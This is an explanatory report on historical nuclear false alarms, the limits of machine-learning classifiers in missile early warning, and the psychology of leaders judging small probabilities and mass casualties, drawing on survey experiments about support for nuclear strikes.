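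The best reason to doubt the warning was that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. An article in the National Security Archive's collection points out that an attack on the United States made little sense while he was there. Accounts of the response vary. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* says the North American air defence command, NORAD, went to its highest alert, while Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes air bases waiting for an alert with bombers ready on the runways. Engineers later adjusted the radar system to reject echoes from the moon.

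The alarm of 9 November 1979 was much more convincing. Someone at NORAD accidentally fed data from a test scenario into the live warning computers, and the displays showed an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) notes that the warning appeared at four command centres at once. Their agreement was very weak evidence of a real attack. According to a memorandum to President Jimmy Carter, also in the National Security Archive, the system automatically passed such warnings from NORAD to the other centres, so all four were showing the same mistake.

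Officers checked the sensors for independent evidence of an attack. When satellite data had not confirmed one after six minutes, they concluded that there was none, according to Gulf News. By then ten interceptors had taken off. Retellings of such events can be unreliable. Gulf News reports that missile bases were on a "low level alert", while Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Kimball also dates a famous night-time call to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to June 1980, whereas the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates it to this alarm.

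NORAD responded by building a separate test centre so that nobody would need to run tests on the live system. The centre cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

The next fault was in the communications equipment. Early on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Some minutes later, a display at the Pentagon's command centre showed 200 missiles launched from submarines.

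Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow any pattern an attack would produce, and the displays at different command posts showed different attacks. In 1979 the false displays had matched one another, which made the error harder to spot.

The cause was a faulty chip worth less than 50 cents. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as an attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. On 6 June NORAD deliberately reproduced the fault by running the equipment in the same configuration. Bomber crews started their engines again, although by then commanders knew the system was producing false reports.

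The repairs for this design oversight were simple. NORAD changed the format of the test message, added checks on outgoing data and installed a display so that its officers could see what it was sending, which they previously could not. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's reports with the direct sensor feeds before alerting crews.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had judged the data correctly and prevented any irrevocable step. GAO wrote that the recent false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis. Both can be right, since Soviet leaders could have reacted to American alerts even if no American was about to launch. Documents in the National Security Archive's collection show that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained about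 the false alarms.

The episode also gives some reason to doubt the human part of the system. The officers could see that the sensors showed nothing, but the alarm lasted for about half an hour. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the matter formally. The conference's procedures included preparing an airborne command post in the Pacific for take-off, and the plane took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

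The other two alarms that reached a threat assessment conference in those 18 months were triggered by real objects. In October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile from a submarine. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles for training. The sensors correctly detected a launch, but the early path of one missile suggested that it could hit the United States.

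Even counting the alarms is difficult because official records conflict. GAO lists 6 June as a fifth threat assessment conference, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memorandum from that day, records that officers kept the alarm below that level. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told Carter to expect more false alerts but to trust the "human safeguards". In 1985 GAO told Congress that NORAD had addressed the earlier problems but that false events had not stopped.

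### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

The most famous false alarm occurred in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov was the officer in charge of a bunker near Moscow where staff checked warnings from Oko, a new satellite system. Oko reported one American missile launch and then four more. Relations with the West were very bad, and Soviet leaders worried that a coming NATO exercise might be cover for an attack, so Petrov could take little reassurance from the base rate.

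Sunlight probably caused the alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, calculated that the satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun were in line at the time. High clouds could then have reflected far more infrared light into the sensor than its designers had allowed for. The alignment occurs near the equinox, which may be why nobody had encountered the problem before.

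Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that he distrusted the new satellites and that the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual. In Bayesian terms, he thought a real attack would rarely look like this, whereas a fault in a new system easily could. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup, so that at least one satellite would have a view free of reflections. Engineers later changed the software to filter out such events.

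The sources disagree about what Petrov did. Forden and colleagues write that he took no action, and that the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically. Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) write in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that he called headquarters to report a malfunction. In other accounts, the computer sent the alarm up the chain of command and Petrov telephoned to insist that it was false.

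They disagree more seriously about whether Petrov prevented a war. Nazir and Imtiaz think a retaliatory strike would have been almost certain. So does the political scientist Nathan Orlando, according to a summary of his article on AI and deterrence by the Russian-language broadcaster RTVI. The opposing case is that in 1983 the Soviet Union planned to absorb an attack before retaliating, and was only beginning to develop the ability to launch while an attack was under way. Either course meant waiting for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. There were also at least three levels of command between Petrov's bunker and a decision, and a satellite warning could at most have produced a preliminary order to ready the forces.

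The opposing case is stronger because it rests on how the Soviet system worked, while the popular version assumes that the system worked like the American one. We cannot tell from war plans how frightened leaders would have behaved, and Forden and colleagues consider the launch arrangements of the time unclear. Even so, the incident is better evidence that an officer can correctly doubt a machine than that one officer saved the world.

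Petrov's argument about numbers would not have worked on 25 January 1995, when Russian radar operators detected a single rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. Scientists had launched it to study the northern lights, but its early flight resembled that of an American submarine-launched missile. A single missile could have been the start of a larger attack if its warhead exploded high above Russia and blinded the radars. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

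Within minutes the radars showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Relations with the United States were also fairly good, and there was no crisis that could explain a surprise attack. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews. Norway and Russia later improved their notification procedures. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a joint centre for sharing launch data, but it never opened. Analysts still disagree about how seriously Yeltsin's staff took the warning.

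### What a machine-learning classifier would change

A machine-learning classifier is software that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into categories, such as "missile" and "not a missile". Suppose a classifier cuts serious false alarms tenfold, from one every 1,000 days to one every 10,000, and still detects 99% of attacks. In the example, the probability that a peacetime alarm is real would rise from about 1% to about 9%. Even with this improvement, which would be a remarkable engineering success, about ten out of eleven alarms would still be false.

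Those figures understate the benefit in one respect. Over 30 years there would be about one serious false alarm instead of eleven, which would leave fewer chances for a fatal mistake. But officers who saw so few alarms might overestimate the chance that the next one was real, which would be only 9%.

To make a peacetime alarm 90% likely to be real, the classifier would have to cut false alarms to about one every 2,500 years. Engineers could not prove this in practice, because by the rule of three they would need more than 7,000 years of operation without a false alarm to be 95% confident. They can replay recorded sensor data much faster than real time, but the recordings do not contain causes of false alarms that have not happened yet.

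Developers also have no recordings of a real nuclear attack, only data from missile tests, space launches and simulations. In 1980, American satellites were already matching the infrared signatures of Soviet missiles against those of earlier launches. Developers can use such data to train a classifier to recognize a missile, but the data contain much less information about an attack, which might involve hundreds of missiles at once, decoys, jamming or weapons that the enemy had never tested in view of the sensors.

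Simulated attacks used in place of real ones reflect their designers' assumptions about how an enemy would attack. In the false alarm of November 1979, the data came from a test scenario, so a classifier trained on similar scenarios would probably have classified them as an attack. Officers found the error by checking whether satellites had detected anything. A classifier could make the same check only if its designers had given it the separate satellite data.

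Machine-learning classifiers perform best on data that resemble their training examples, and they can assign high confidence to wrong answers when the data are unfamiliar. Moonrise over Thule and sunlight on clouds over Montana were both unfamiliar when they first caused false alarms. Engineers could correct for each afterwards, but the next false alarm is likely to have a different cause. An enemy could also look for inputs that make the software fail.

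Without real attacks, nobody can check whether the software's confidence scores for attack warnings are well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the cases scored at 90% turn out to be real. The scores also depend on how common attacks were in the training data. Suppose developers used equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, and the software is perfectly calibrated on that mixture. An attack is then about 16 times as likely as a harmless event to receive a score of 94%. The correct probability that a signal with this score is an attack is about 0.02% if one suspicious signal in 100,000 is real, and about 14% if one in 100 is.

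An officer who sees "94%" on a screen may not know which base rate the software uses. If that rate already accounts for the political crisis, an officer who then adjusts for the crisis counts the same evidence twice. Nazir and Imtiaz use the same figure to contrast Petrov, who knew how his satellites worked and how they could fail, with an official who receives a score from a model whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct. Their comparison is not based on tests of warning software, but the arithmetic supports their concern.

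Disinformation can also distort the base rate, the third number in Bayes' rule. Nazir and Imtiaz describe how AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread on social media during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. An officer who believed such a fake would have reason to treat the next alarm as far more likely to be real, even though the fake had not affected any sensor.

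The officers in June 1980 could compare NORAD's numbers with direct sensor feeds. That becomes harder if software combines everything into a single assessment. Calling NORAD would also help little if nobody there could explain how the software reached its answer. Mishra and Reiner note that planners have historically preferred systems with transparent and predictable reasoning, in which the same input always produces the same output. Predictable software can still be wrong, as it was in 1983, but engineers can usually find out why.

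John Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that when several AI systems use one another's output, a small error in one could spread through the others and leave leaders with false confidence in the result. Leaders might not even know that AI had shaped an intelligence report from outside the nuclear system. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI, which writes text and makes images, in assessments that support nuclear planning.

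### The case for AI, and current projects

The strongest argument for AI in early warning is that people already struggle with the volume of data. Officers can rarely tell from a single sensor whether an alarm is real, and data-fusion software could show them contradictory evidence sooner. But the software would have to keep the sources separate enough for officers to notice contradictions between them. If it merged them into a single high-confidence assessment, it would hide the kind of disagreement that exposed the false data in June 1980.

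Technical faults caused several of the worst false alarms, so the record also supports Agahi's aim of spotting faulty equipment. It gives less support for using machine learning to do this, because NORAD dealt with the 1980 fault through ordinary error checks and a new message format, which engineers could test completely. Machine learning is more likely to help with gradual or unusual faults that no one has written a rule for.

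Faster analysis could also give leaders more time. If software assessed an alarm two minutes faster, a president with less than ten minutes to decide could use those minutes to wait for radar data. The earlier example shows how much the odds of a real attack can change when radar detects no missiles. But the extra time helps only if commanders leave it to the president instead of seeking a decision sooner.

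Nazir and Imtiaz describe a "default-to-delay" proposal, in which the system would automatically add time to the process when it receives unusual inputs. This rule suits a leader who thinks F is much larger than M. But an enemy might deliberately create strange inputs just before a real attack. Hart and Goldwater wondered in 1980 whether command posts could have dealt with an attack that followed a burst of false data.

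The best-documented projects are NORAD's Pathfinder, Northrop Grumman's missile-tracking software and the Defense Innovation Unit's plans for data fusion, all of them American. According to Mishra and Reiner, Pathfinder has let operators assess threats faster. STRATCOM said in 2025 that it needed data scientists with AI expertise to make full use of the technology, which suggests that much of the work was still to be done.

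In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he considered the use of AI in neighbouring systems almost certain. Mishra and Reiner say AI is already in use, but they count older rule-based programs as AI, while Shanahan is mainly concerned with newer systems.

The most useful public evidence about missile-warning software would be its false-alarm rate on data not used to train it, and its results on kinds of events absent from the training data. Agahi's account of the Northrop software includes neither.

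## How people judge very small probabilities

An accurate probability is of little use if the person who hears it gives it the wrong weight. Psychologists have found that people who are told that an event has a small probability tend to choose as if it were more likely than that, while people who know a rare event only from experience tend to choose as if it were less likely than it is.

### When someone states the probability

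The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed prospect theory to describe how people choose between gambles. In this theory, each loss counts in proportion to a "decision weight" rather than to its probability, as it would in an expected-loss calculation. The weight is usually higher than the probability when the probability is small, and lower when it is large. This distortion, called probability weighting, need not involve a false belief, because someone can know that a probability is 1% and still act as if it were 4%.

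Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated the weights from the choices of 25 graduate students. Each student compared gambles, such as a 1% chance of losing $400, with a series of sure amounts, which showed what sure loss or gain seemed as bad or as good as the gamble. The curve they fitted to the answers is

w(p) = p^d ÷ [p^d + (1 − p)^d]^(1/d),

where p is the stated probability, w(p) is its weight, and d controls the distortion. If d were 1, the weight would equal the probability. The median value of d was 0.69 for losses and 0.61 for gains. For a 1% chance of a loss, the top of the fraction is 0.01^0.69, or about 0.042, and the bottom is about 1.05, so the weight is about 4%.

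| Stated probability of a loss | Weight in the choice |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 4% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |

The top two rows are the most relevant to nuclear risk and the least reliable. Tversky and Kahneman claim a good fit only for probabilities between 5% and 95%, and they warn that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether. Only two of their gambles involved a 1% chance of a loss. The median student judged a 1% chance of losing $400 to be as bad as a sure loss of $14, three and a half times the expected loss. For a 1% chance of losing $200, the equivalent sure loss was $3, one and a half times the expected loss.

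It would be easy to conclude that overweighting makes a leader more likely to launch on a false alarm. The formula suggests otherwise. In the previous section, launching was better only if p × M > (1 − p) × F, where F is the cost of a mistaken launch and M the cost of wrongly waiting. A leader who used decision weights would launch only if w(p) × M > w(1 − p) × F. Both weights have the same denominator, so it cancels, leaving

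(p/(1 − p))^0.69 > F/M.

If F is nine times M, the probability of a real attack needed to justify a launch rises from 90% to 96% (odds of about 24:1). The crisis alarm with a 91% chance of being real would no longer justify a launch, because the 9% chance that it is false gets extra weight. For starting bomber engines, where M was a thousand times F, the threshold falls from 0.1% to about 0.005%. Overweighting would therefore encourage precautions that do little harm if the alarm is false, and discourage a launch.

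This calculation is only an illustration. The 0.69 comes from students considering small sums of money, and the calculation leaves out how prospect theory values losses of different sizes. It also assumes that the leader pays equal attention to both possible mistakes, but during an alarm, incoming missiles are probably much easier to picture than a faulty chip.

### When people learn from experience

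In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues compared two ways of learning about a risk. They asked 100 students in Israel to choose between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw only two buttons, one for each gamble, and each click showed a random outcome from that gamble. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money.

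In one problem, students chose between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the description, 64% took the sure loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by clicking. In another, they chose between a 2.5% chance of winning 32 points and a 25% chance of winning 3. Of those who read the description, 64% took the 2.5% chance, compared with 12% of those who learned by clicking. Across six such problems, the groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, and five of the six differences were statistically significant.

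The students who clicked made too few draws, with a median of 15 split between two buttons, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Students also gave more weight to recent draws, and the last few draws are unlikely to include a rare event. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

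Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that the effect is mostly sampling error. On their account, the students gave reasonable weight to what they had seen, but their sample was unrepresentative. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argued that people underweight rare events more than sampling error explains. The dispute matters for theories of choice but much less for nuclear war, because everyone has the same unrepresentative sample of 81 years without one.

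Applying these results to nuclear leaders is an inference, since the rarest event in the experiment had a probability of 2.5% and a point was worth two cents. But if they do apply, decades without nuclear war would tend to make officials neglect the risk. If the risk were 1% a year, an official with a 30-year career would have a 74% chance of retiring without having seen a nuclear war. A crisis, or a briefing that describes an attack in vivid detail, would tend to make officials overweight the risk. The same person could therefore do too little to prevent nuclear war in quiet years and expect it too readily in a crisis. Kennedy's high estimate of the odds of war in 1962 might be an example of overweighting, though it might also have been right.

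Most leaders have both a description of the risk and experience with it. In later experiments that gave people both, they at first preferred a sure loss of 1 to a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, but switched to the gamble after fewer than five rounds of feedback. This suggests that a single briefing on nuclear risk would soon lose its effect.

Officers on warning duty learn from experience that alarms are false, which is roughly right in peacetime. That assumption becomes dangerous in a crisis, when a real attack is more likely but the officers still remember only false alarms.

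### When the probability drops out

People sometimes ignore small probabilities. In laboratory studies of insurance, people bought more cover against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones, although standard economic theory predicts the opposite. One explanation is that people ignore any risk whose probability is below some threshold. Another is that they dislike sure losses, including premiums, so much that they would rather risk a large loss. *Decision Making for Low Probability Events* presents a framework for analysing how people protect themselves, and includes threshold models among the ways they might decide.

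Camerer and Kunreuther's *Decision Processes for Low Probability Events* (1989) surveyed choices about unlikely events with severe consequences and found that expected utility theory, in which people weigh outcomes by their probabilities, describes these choices poorly. It also reports that people react to vagueness in a low probability in ways the theory does not justify. Such vagueness is hard to avoid with nuclear war, because reasonable estimates of its probability differ by a factor of ten or more. *High Stakes Decision Making* (2002), a later review, adds that people without training may fail to recognise a high-stakes problem.

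A threshold would help explain why people ignore some small risks and overweight others. They give no weight to a risk below the threshold, but may give too much to one that gets their attention. The way a risk is stated can determine which side of the threshold it falls on. A 0.2% chance of nuclear war each year sounds negligible, but it adds up to about 16% over an 85-year life.

Recent events also affect whether people take a small risk seriously. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) cites evidence that the share of people with earthquake insurance jumps after an earthquake, then declines steadily as memories fade. People on flood plains are far less likely to buy flood insurance if there has been no recent flood. People have had no such reminder of nuclear war since 1945, and few still remember that year.

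Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues that frightened people focus on how bad an outcome would be and lose sight of how likely it is, which he calls probability neglect. In one experiment, people who read a vivid description of a cancer caused by arsenic in drinking water would pay no more to remove the risk when it was ten times larger. In another, people wanted the same payment to accept a 1% chance of a painful but harmless electric shock as to accept a certain one.

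Probability neglect goes further than overweighting. Under the curve with d = 0.69, raising a probability from 1% to 10% still makes its weight about four times larger, whereas under complete neglect the weight would stay the same. That could be disastrous during an alarm, because a leader still terrified by the first report might launch even after the radar had shown nothing.

According to Sunstein, large differences in probability often matter even to frightened people, though less than they should, and people pay more attention to probability when they can see the downsides of ignoring it. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), he writes that terrorists seem to understand that a vivid threat can cause fear out of proportion to the expected harm. A government that makes nuclear threats could exploit the same reaction.

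He also allows that focusing on the worst case may be sensible when nobody can assign a probability. But this gives little guidance to someone facing a nuclear alarm, because either choice could end in catastrophe.

### Confidence, plans and good stories

Leaders can also misjudge how much to trust their own predictions. In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, McDermott (2026) applies three biases of this kind to nuclear leaders. She also discusses the prominence effect, which concerns how people rank competing values.

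Overconfidence means being more confident than one's accuracy justifies. People find it easier to think of reasons they are right than reasons they are wrong, and they improve only with feedback. Weather forecasters predict rain well because they learn the next day whether it rained, but they do worse with rare events such as tornadoes. Nuclear leaders get even less feedback. McDermott adds that overconfident people tend to neglect the base rate, so a president who felt sure of an enemy's intentions might not consider how rare attacks are.

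The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own plans to take less time, cost less and succeed more often than similar plans have in the past. McDermott's example is Vladimir Putin, who expected to win in Ukraine in three days, but the war lasted years. The fallacy makes leaders more likely to start conventional wars that bring heavy losses, and Bennett found that some leaders have considered using nuclear weapons in such wars.

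The illusion of validity is the tendency to trust a prediction too much because the evidence fits a coherent story. In a study that McDermott cites, Scott Plous found that people judged a nuclear war growing out of a NATO-Soviet conflict to be more likely than nuclear war in general. The specific war cannot be more likely, because it is included in the general category. The added detail made the story more convincing even though it made the event less probable. The matching displays in the false alarm of November 1979 were convincing for a similar reason.

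Most of the evidence for these biases comes from laboratories:

| Bias | Evidence from experiments | Evidence from leaders or officials |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Many judgement tasks; war games in which overconfident players attacked more often | Jeffrey Friedman's study of 2,000 national security officials |
| Planning fallacy | People's estimates of how long their own tasks will take | Putin's expectation of a quick victory |
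| Illusion of validity | Plous's study; interviewers' faith in their impressions of job candidates | Donald Trump's reliance on his personal impressions of Putin, Xi Jinping and Kim Jong Un |

The officials Friedman studied are the closest match to the people who would advise on nuclear use, but they aren't heads of state. The cases of Putin and Trump are anecdotes, and a failed invasion doesn't show whether the leader was biased or received poor intelligence. An author looking for overconfidence can also find it in almost any war that went badly.

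McDermott expects the biases to do most harm under "personalist" leaders, who face few institutional limits and choose advisers for loyalty. This is plausible, because an adviser who fears for his job won't tell the leader why a plan might fail. But elected leaders can also avoid unwelcome advice. While planning the 1980 mission to rescue American hostages in Iran, Jimmy Carter held decisive meetings when he knew that Cyrus Vance, his secretary of state and the plan's main opponent, could not attend.

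As a remedy, McDermott suggests that leaders rehearse a checklist of questions they must answer before they can authorise a launch, such as what they value most and what else could explain the evidence. In a crisis lasting days, answering them would take up little of the available time. With less than ten minutes to decide, each question would take time that could be spent waiting for better data, so the list would have to be very short and the leader would need to have practised it.

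### Is nuclear strategy the wrong place for psychology?

Harrington and Downer, in *Homo Atomicus*, argue that cognitive psychology has much less to offer nuclear strategists than economists. Both groups build models around rational actors. Behavioural economists improved the economic models by showing that people err in consistent directions, which made the errors predictable. Harrington and Downer argue that such a correction helps only if the model assumes rationality for a particular reason. They consider four reasons:

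| Why assume that people are rational? | Does the reason suit nuclear strategy? | Does knowing about biases improve the model? |
|---|---|---|
| The model says how people should choose | Yes | No |
| High stakes, clear aims and good advice make people careful | Yes | No |
| Competition removes those who choose badly | No | No |
| Most people choose rationally, or their errors cancel out | No | Yes |

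When a model is used to give advice, people's tendency to get a problem wrong doesn't change the right answer. When it is used to describe leaders who have expert help and strong reasons to think carefully, unthinking errors should be rare. Competition can weed out badly run firms, but states can't learn from nuclear war in the same way because even one would be too destructive. Where competition does work, theorists don't need to know what anyone is thinking, which is why biologists can apply game theory to fish.

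Psychology can still improve models of average behavior. An economist predicting a stock price can use such a model, because he can ignore one foolish investor and only needs to account for mistakes that investors tend to share. Nuclear strategists cannot use these models, because they cannot ignore one foolish president, or one officer like Petrov.

Harrington and Downer also argue that applying these findings to states is a category mistake, because biases belong to human brains and states don't have brains. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle illustrated this kind of mistake with a visitor who sees all the colleges and libraries of Oxford and then asks where the university is. Researchers can assume that a person, a firm or a state is rational, but experimental findings about people don't transfer so easily.

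The claim that high stakes make leaders careful is the weakest part of the argument. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in Beijing where students could earn about three times their monthly income in one session, yet on average they priced a 5% chance of winning at three times its expected value. Asking people for a selling price tends to inflate the figure, and winning money is very different from facing a nuclear attack, but large incentives did not stop the students from overweighting a small chance.

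Harrington and Downer write that nobody makes the most fateful nuclear decisions "without due consideration". This fairly describes a government deciding whether to build a bomb, but not a president with a few minutes to respond to a warning. The consequences of nuclear war may be clear to everyone, but the probability that the alarm is real is not, and the biases in this section distort how people judge it.

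Officers in the warning system have held thousands of conferences on sensor data, so their judgments can also be averaged. If one display format leads officers to neglect the base rate more often than another, engineers can measure the difference and choose the better format. A small improvement is valuable even for a one-time decision. If a clearer briefing cut the chance of a mistaken launch order from 2% to 1%, it would halve the expected loss from that mistake, although nobody could predict what a particular president would do.

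Harrington and Downer's argument about predicting individuals is better supported. When Tversky and Kahneman's students valued the same gambles in different sessions, the correlation between their answers averaged only 0.55, where 1 means perfect agreement. An analyst who put 0.69 into a model of one leader's behaviour would claim far more precision than the experiment supports.

The charge of a category mistake is serious for theories about how states deter one another over decades, but much weaker for a US launch order, which one person has the authority to give. Harrington and Downer do not call either of their critiques definitive, and they accept that individuals, "with all their biases", can have real influence inside large organisations. They suggest studying how bureaucracies and biases interact, for example when officials decide whether to pass a warning up the chain of command.

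## How large losses and the options on offer shape the choice

Even a leader who knew exactly how likely an attack was would still have to decide how much the deaths matter. Probability weighting distorts the probability in an expected loss, but people can misjudge the size of the loss just as badly. Their judgement also depends on which options they see side by side.

### Why twenty times the deaths may not feel twenty times worse

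Psychic numbing is the weakening of emotional response as the number of victims grows. Psychologists often draw felt loss as a curve that rises steeply for the first few deaths and then flattens. If, for illustration, the felt loss from n deaths were √n, two million deaths would feel only about 4.5 times as bad as 100,000, despite being 20 times as many.

The same curve affects how much saving lives seems to matter. Cutting deaths from 8,000 to zero would remove a felt loss of about 89, while cutting them from 20,000 to 12,000 would remove only about 32, although both save 8,000 lives. Slovic and Lin (2020) trace such errors to fast, intuitive reactions that helped early humans survive and still work well in daily life, but may be the worst way to decide about nuclear weapons.

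The prominence effect is the tendency to choose according to the one aim that is easiest to defend and to neglect the rest. The psychologist Slovic (2023) attributes it to the need to justify actions. People can say they value foreign lives without defending any decision, but when they have to act, they favour the aim they can best defend, which for a government is usually national security. In *Preventing Nuclear War*, a project description, he writes that he first studied both effects in responses to genocide and found that war illustrates them even more powerfully.

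Comparison effects arise because people find a large number hard to judge without another to compare it with. A strike that kills 100,000 people looks horrifying next to no strike, but almost restrained next to one that kills 2 million. In one version, the decoy effect, adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* (2025) gives the example of a cinema that offers a medium popcorn mostly to make the large look like a good deal, with small priced at $4, medium at $7.50 and large at $8.

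### A war with Iran

In 2017 the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested whether Americans would still make a choice like Harry Truman's in 1945. Participants read about a ground war in Iran that would kill another 20,000 American soldiers. The president could end the war at once with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. The strike would kill 100,000 civilians in one version of the story and 2 million in another.

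According to Scientific American, about 56% approved of the smaller strike and 48% of the larger one. The larger strike would have killed twenty times as many civilians, yet approval was only eight percentage points lower. About 59% would have supported a president who ordered the strike, whichever size it was, so some people who would not have chosen it themselves were willing to back it.

Slovic and four colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and also asked participants for their views on abortion, guns, immigration and the death penalty. The more restrictive or punitive domestic policies people supported, the more likely they were to support the strike. The researchers took this as evidence of "punitiveness", a general wish to punish people who seem to deserve it.

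*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest version of the study, a survey of 2,957 American adults in September and October 2024. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform that pays people modest sums to answer surveys, and sought equal numbers of men and women and of Democrats and Republicans. Each participant read one of fourteen versions of the Iranian war scenario, assigned at random.

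The fourteen versions combined seven descriptions of American losses with two sizes of nuclear strike, one killing 100,000 civilians and the other 2 million. In five of the descriptions, the United States would lose 100, 1,000, 8,000, 20,000 or 40,000 soldiers if it continued the ground war, and none if it launched a strike. In the sixth, a strike would reduce the losses from 20,000 to 12,000. The seventh described only political tension and public opposition to the war, without mentioning troop losses. In every version, the United States would eventually win with or without a strike.

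Support for the smaller strike rose from 13.8% when the article participants read did not mention troop losses to 50% when it projected 40,000 losses. Support for the larger strike rose from 14.8% to 35.9% between the same two conditions. With 100 soldiers at risk, more than a fifth of participants chose a strike, which meant killing at least 1,000 Iranian civilians for every American saved.

The two strikes were about equally popular until projected troop losses reached 8,000, when the smaller one started to become more popular. Comments suggest that some people were comparing the number of civilians killed with the number of soldiers saved. With projected losses of 40,000 troops, the smaller strike kills 2.5 civilians for each soldier saved and the larger one kills 50. One participant found a ratio of 5:1 "more acceptable to stomach".

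The version in which a strike cut losses from 20,000 to 12,000 soldiers tested the flattening curve directly. As the curve predicts, fewer people supported this strike than one that cut losses from 8,000 to zero. But ending the killing of American troops also achieves something that reducing it does not, so numbing alone does not explain the result.

Highly punitive people were almost five times as likely as the least punitive to support a strike. Overall, 43.5% of Republicans and 20.6% of Democrats supported the smaller strike, but the gap disappeared among highly punitive people, at 46.9% and 46.7%. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* concludes that the difference between the parties is mainly psychological. This is hard to establish because the punitiveness index includes views on gun rights, abortion and closing the southern border, which are a large part of what separates the parties. Comparing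 people with the same score therefore partly removes the political difference it is supposed to explain.

Women were more likely than men to choose a strike in all ten versions in which it would save every soldier at risk. Men were more likely to choose it when the article did not mention troop losses. The researchers had predicted this reversal because they thought women were more concerned about protecting the troops. Women who supported a strike were also more likely than men who did to support it only slightly.

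### What changed when both strikes were available

Later in the survey, participants learned that the military had revised its plan and could now hit either of two targets, one with 100,000 expected deaths and the other with 2 million. They could choose either strike or continue the ground war. Group A had first seen only the smaller strike, and Group B only the larger one.

| Choice | Group A | Group B |
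|---|---|---|
| First question: the one strike on offer | 31.6% | 27.6% |
| Second question: smaller strike | 28.2% | 34.9% |
| Second question: larger strike | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| Second question: either strike | 32.2% | 40.0% |

Group A tested the decoy effect, which predicts that adding the larger strike would make the smaller one more popular. Support for the smaller strike instead fell by more than three points. Thirty-nine people moved from the ground war to the smaller strike, as predicted, but 45 moved from the smaller strike to the larger one, and 36 gave up on bombing altogether. Some of those 36 did so because seeing the two death tolls together made them reconsider killing civilians.

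In Group B, total support for a nuclear strike rose by more than twelve points. Scientific American attributed the popularity of the "better bomb" to the decoy effect, but *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* rejects this explanation for Group B, where the new option was the less destructive one. It attributes the rise to participants comparing the new option with the larger strike. One participant who switched called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain".

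Fixed preferences could explain some of this rise. Someone who always preferred the smaller strike to the ground war, and the ground war to the larger strike, would choose the ground war at first and switch to the smaller strike once it became available. Group A's choices show roughly how much support for a strike to expect from people with fixed preferences, because people were assigned to the groups at random and both groups ended up with the same three options. If the order had made no difference, about 32% of Group B would have chosen a strike, but 40% did. Fixed preferences can therefore account for about five points of the rise, and the other eight seem to come from having considered the larger strike first. With more than 1,200 people in each group, an eight-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

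An eight-point effect is still worrying, because real planners may present options in sequence. Mintz, Geva and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Effect of Dynamic and Static Choice Sets on Political Decision Making* that earlier studies of political decisions used only fixed lists of options, whereas new options can appear while a leader is deciding. An adviser who began with an enormous strike could, deliberately or not, make a smaller one look moderate.

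The switches also help explain why the number of civilian deaths had so little effect on answers to the first question. Of the roughly 340 people who first chose to kill 2 million, 259 switched to the smaller strike when they could. Most of them evidently cared about the difference in deaths and were not simply after the harshest punishment. This fits psychic numbing, because the comparison made the difference easier to feel. It fits the prominence effect equally well, because the smaller strike protected the troops just as completely, so people could choose it without giving up any of the aim that mattered most to them.

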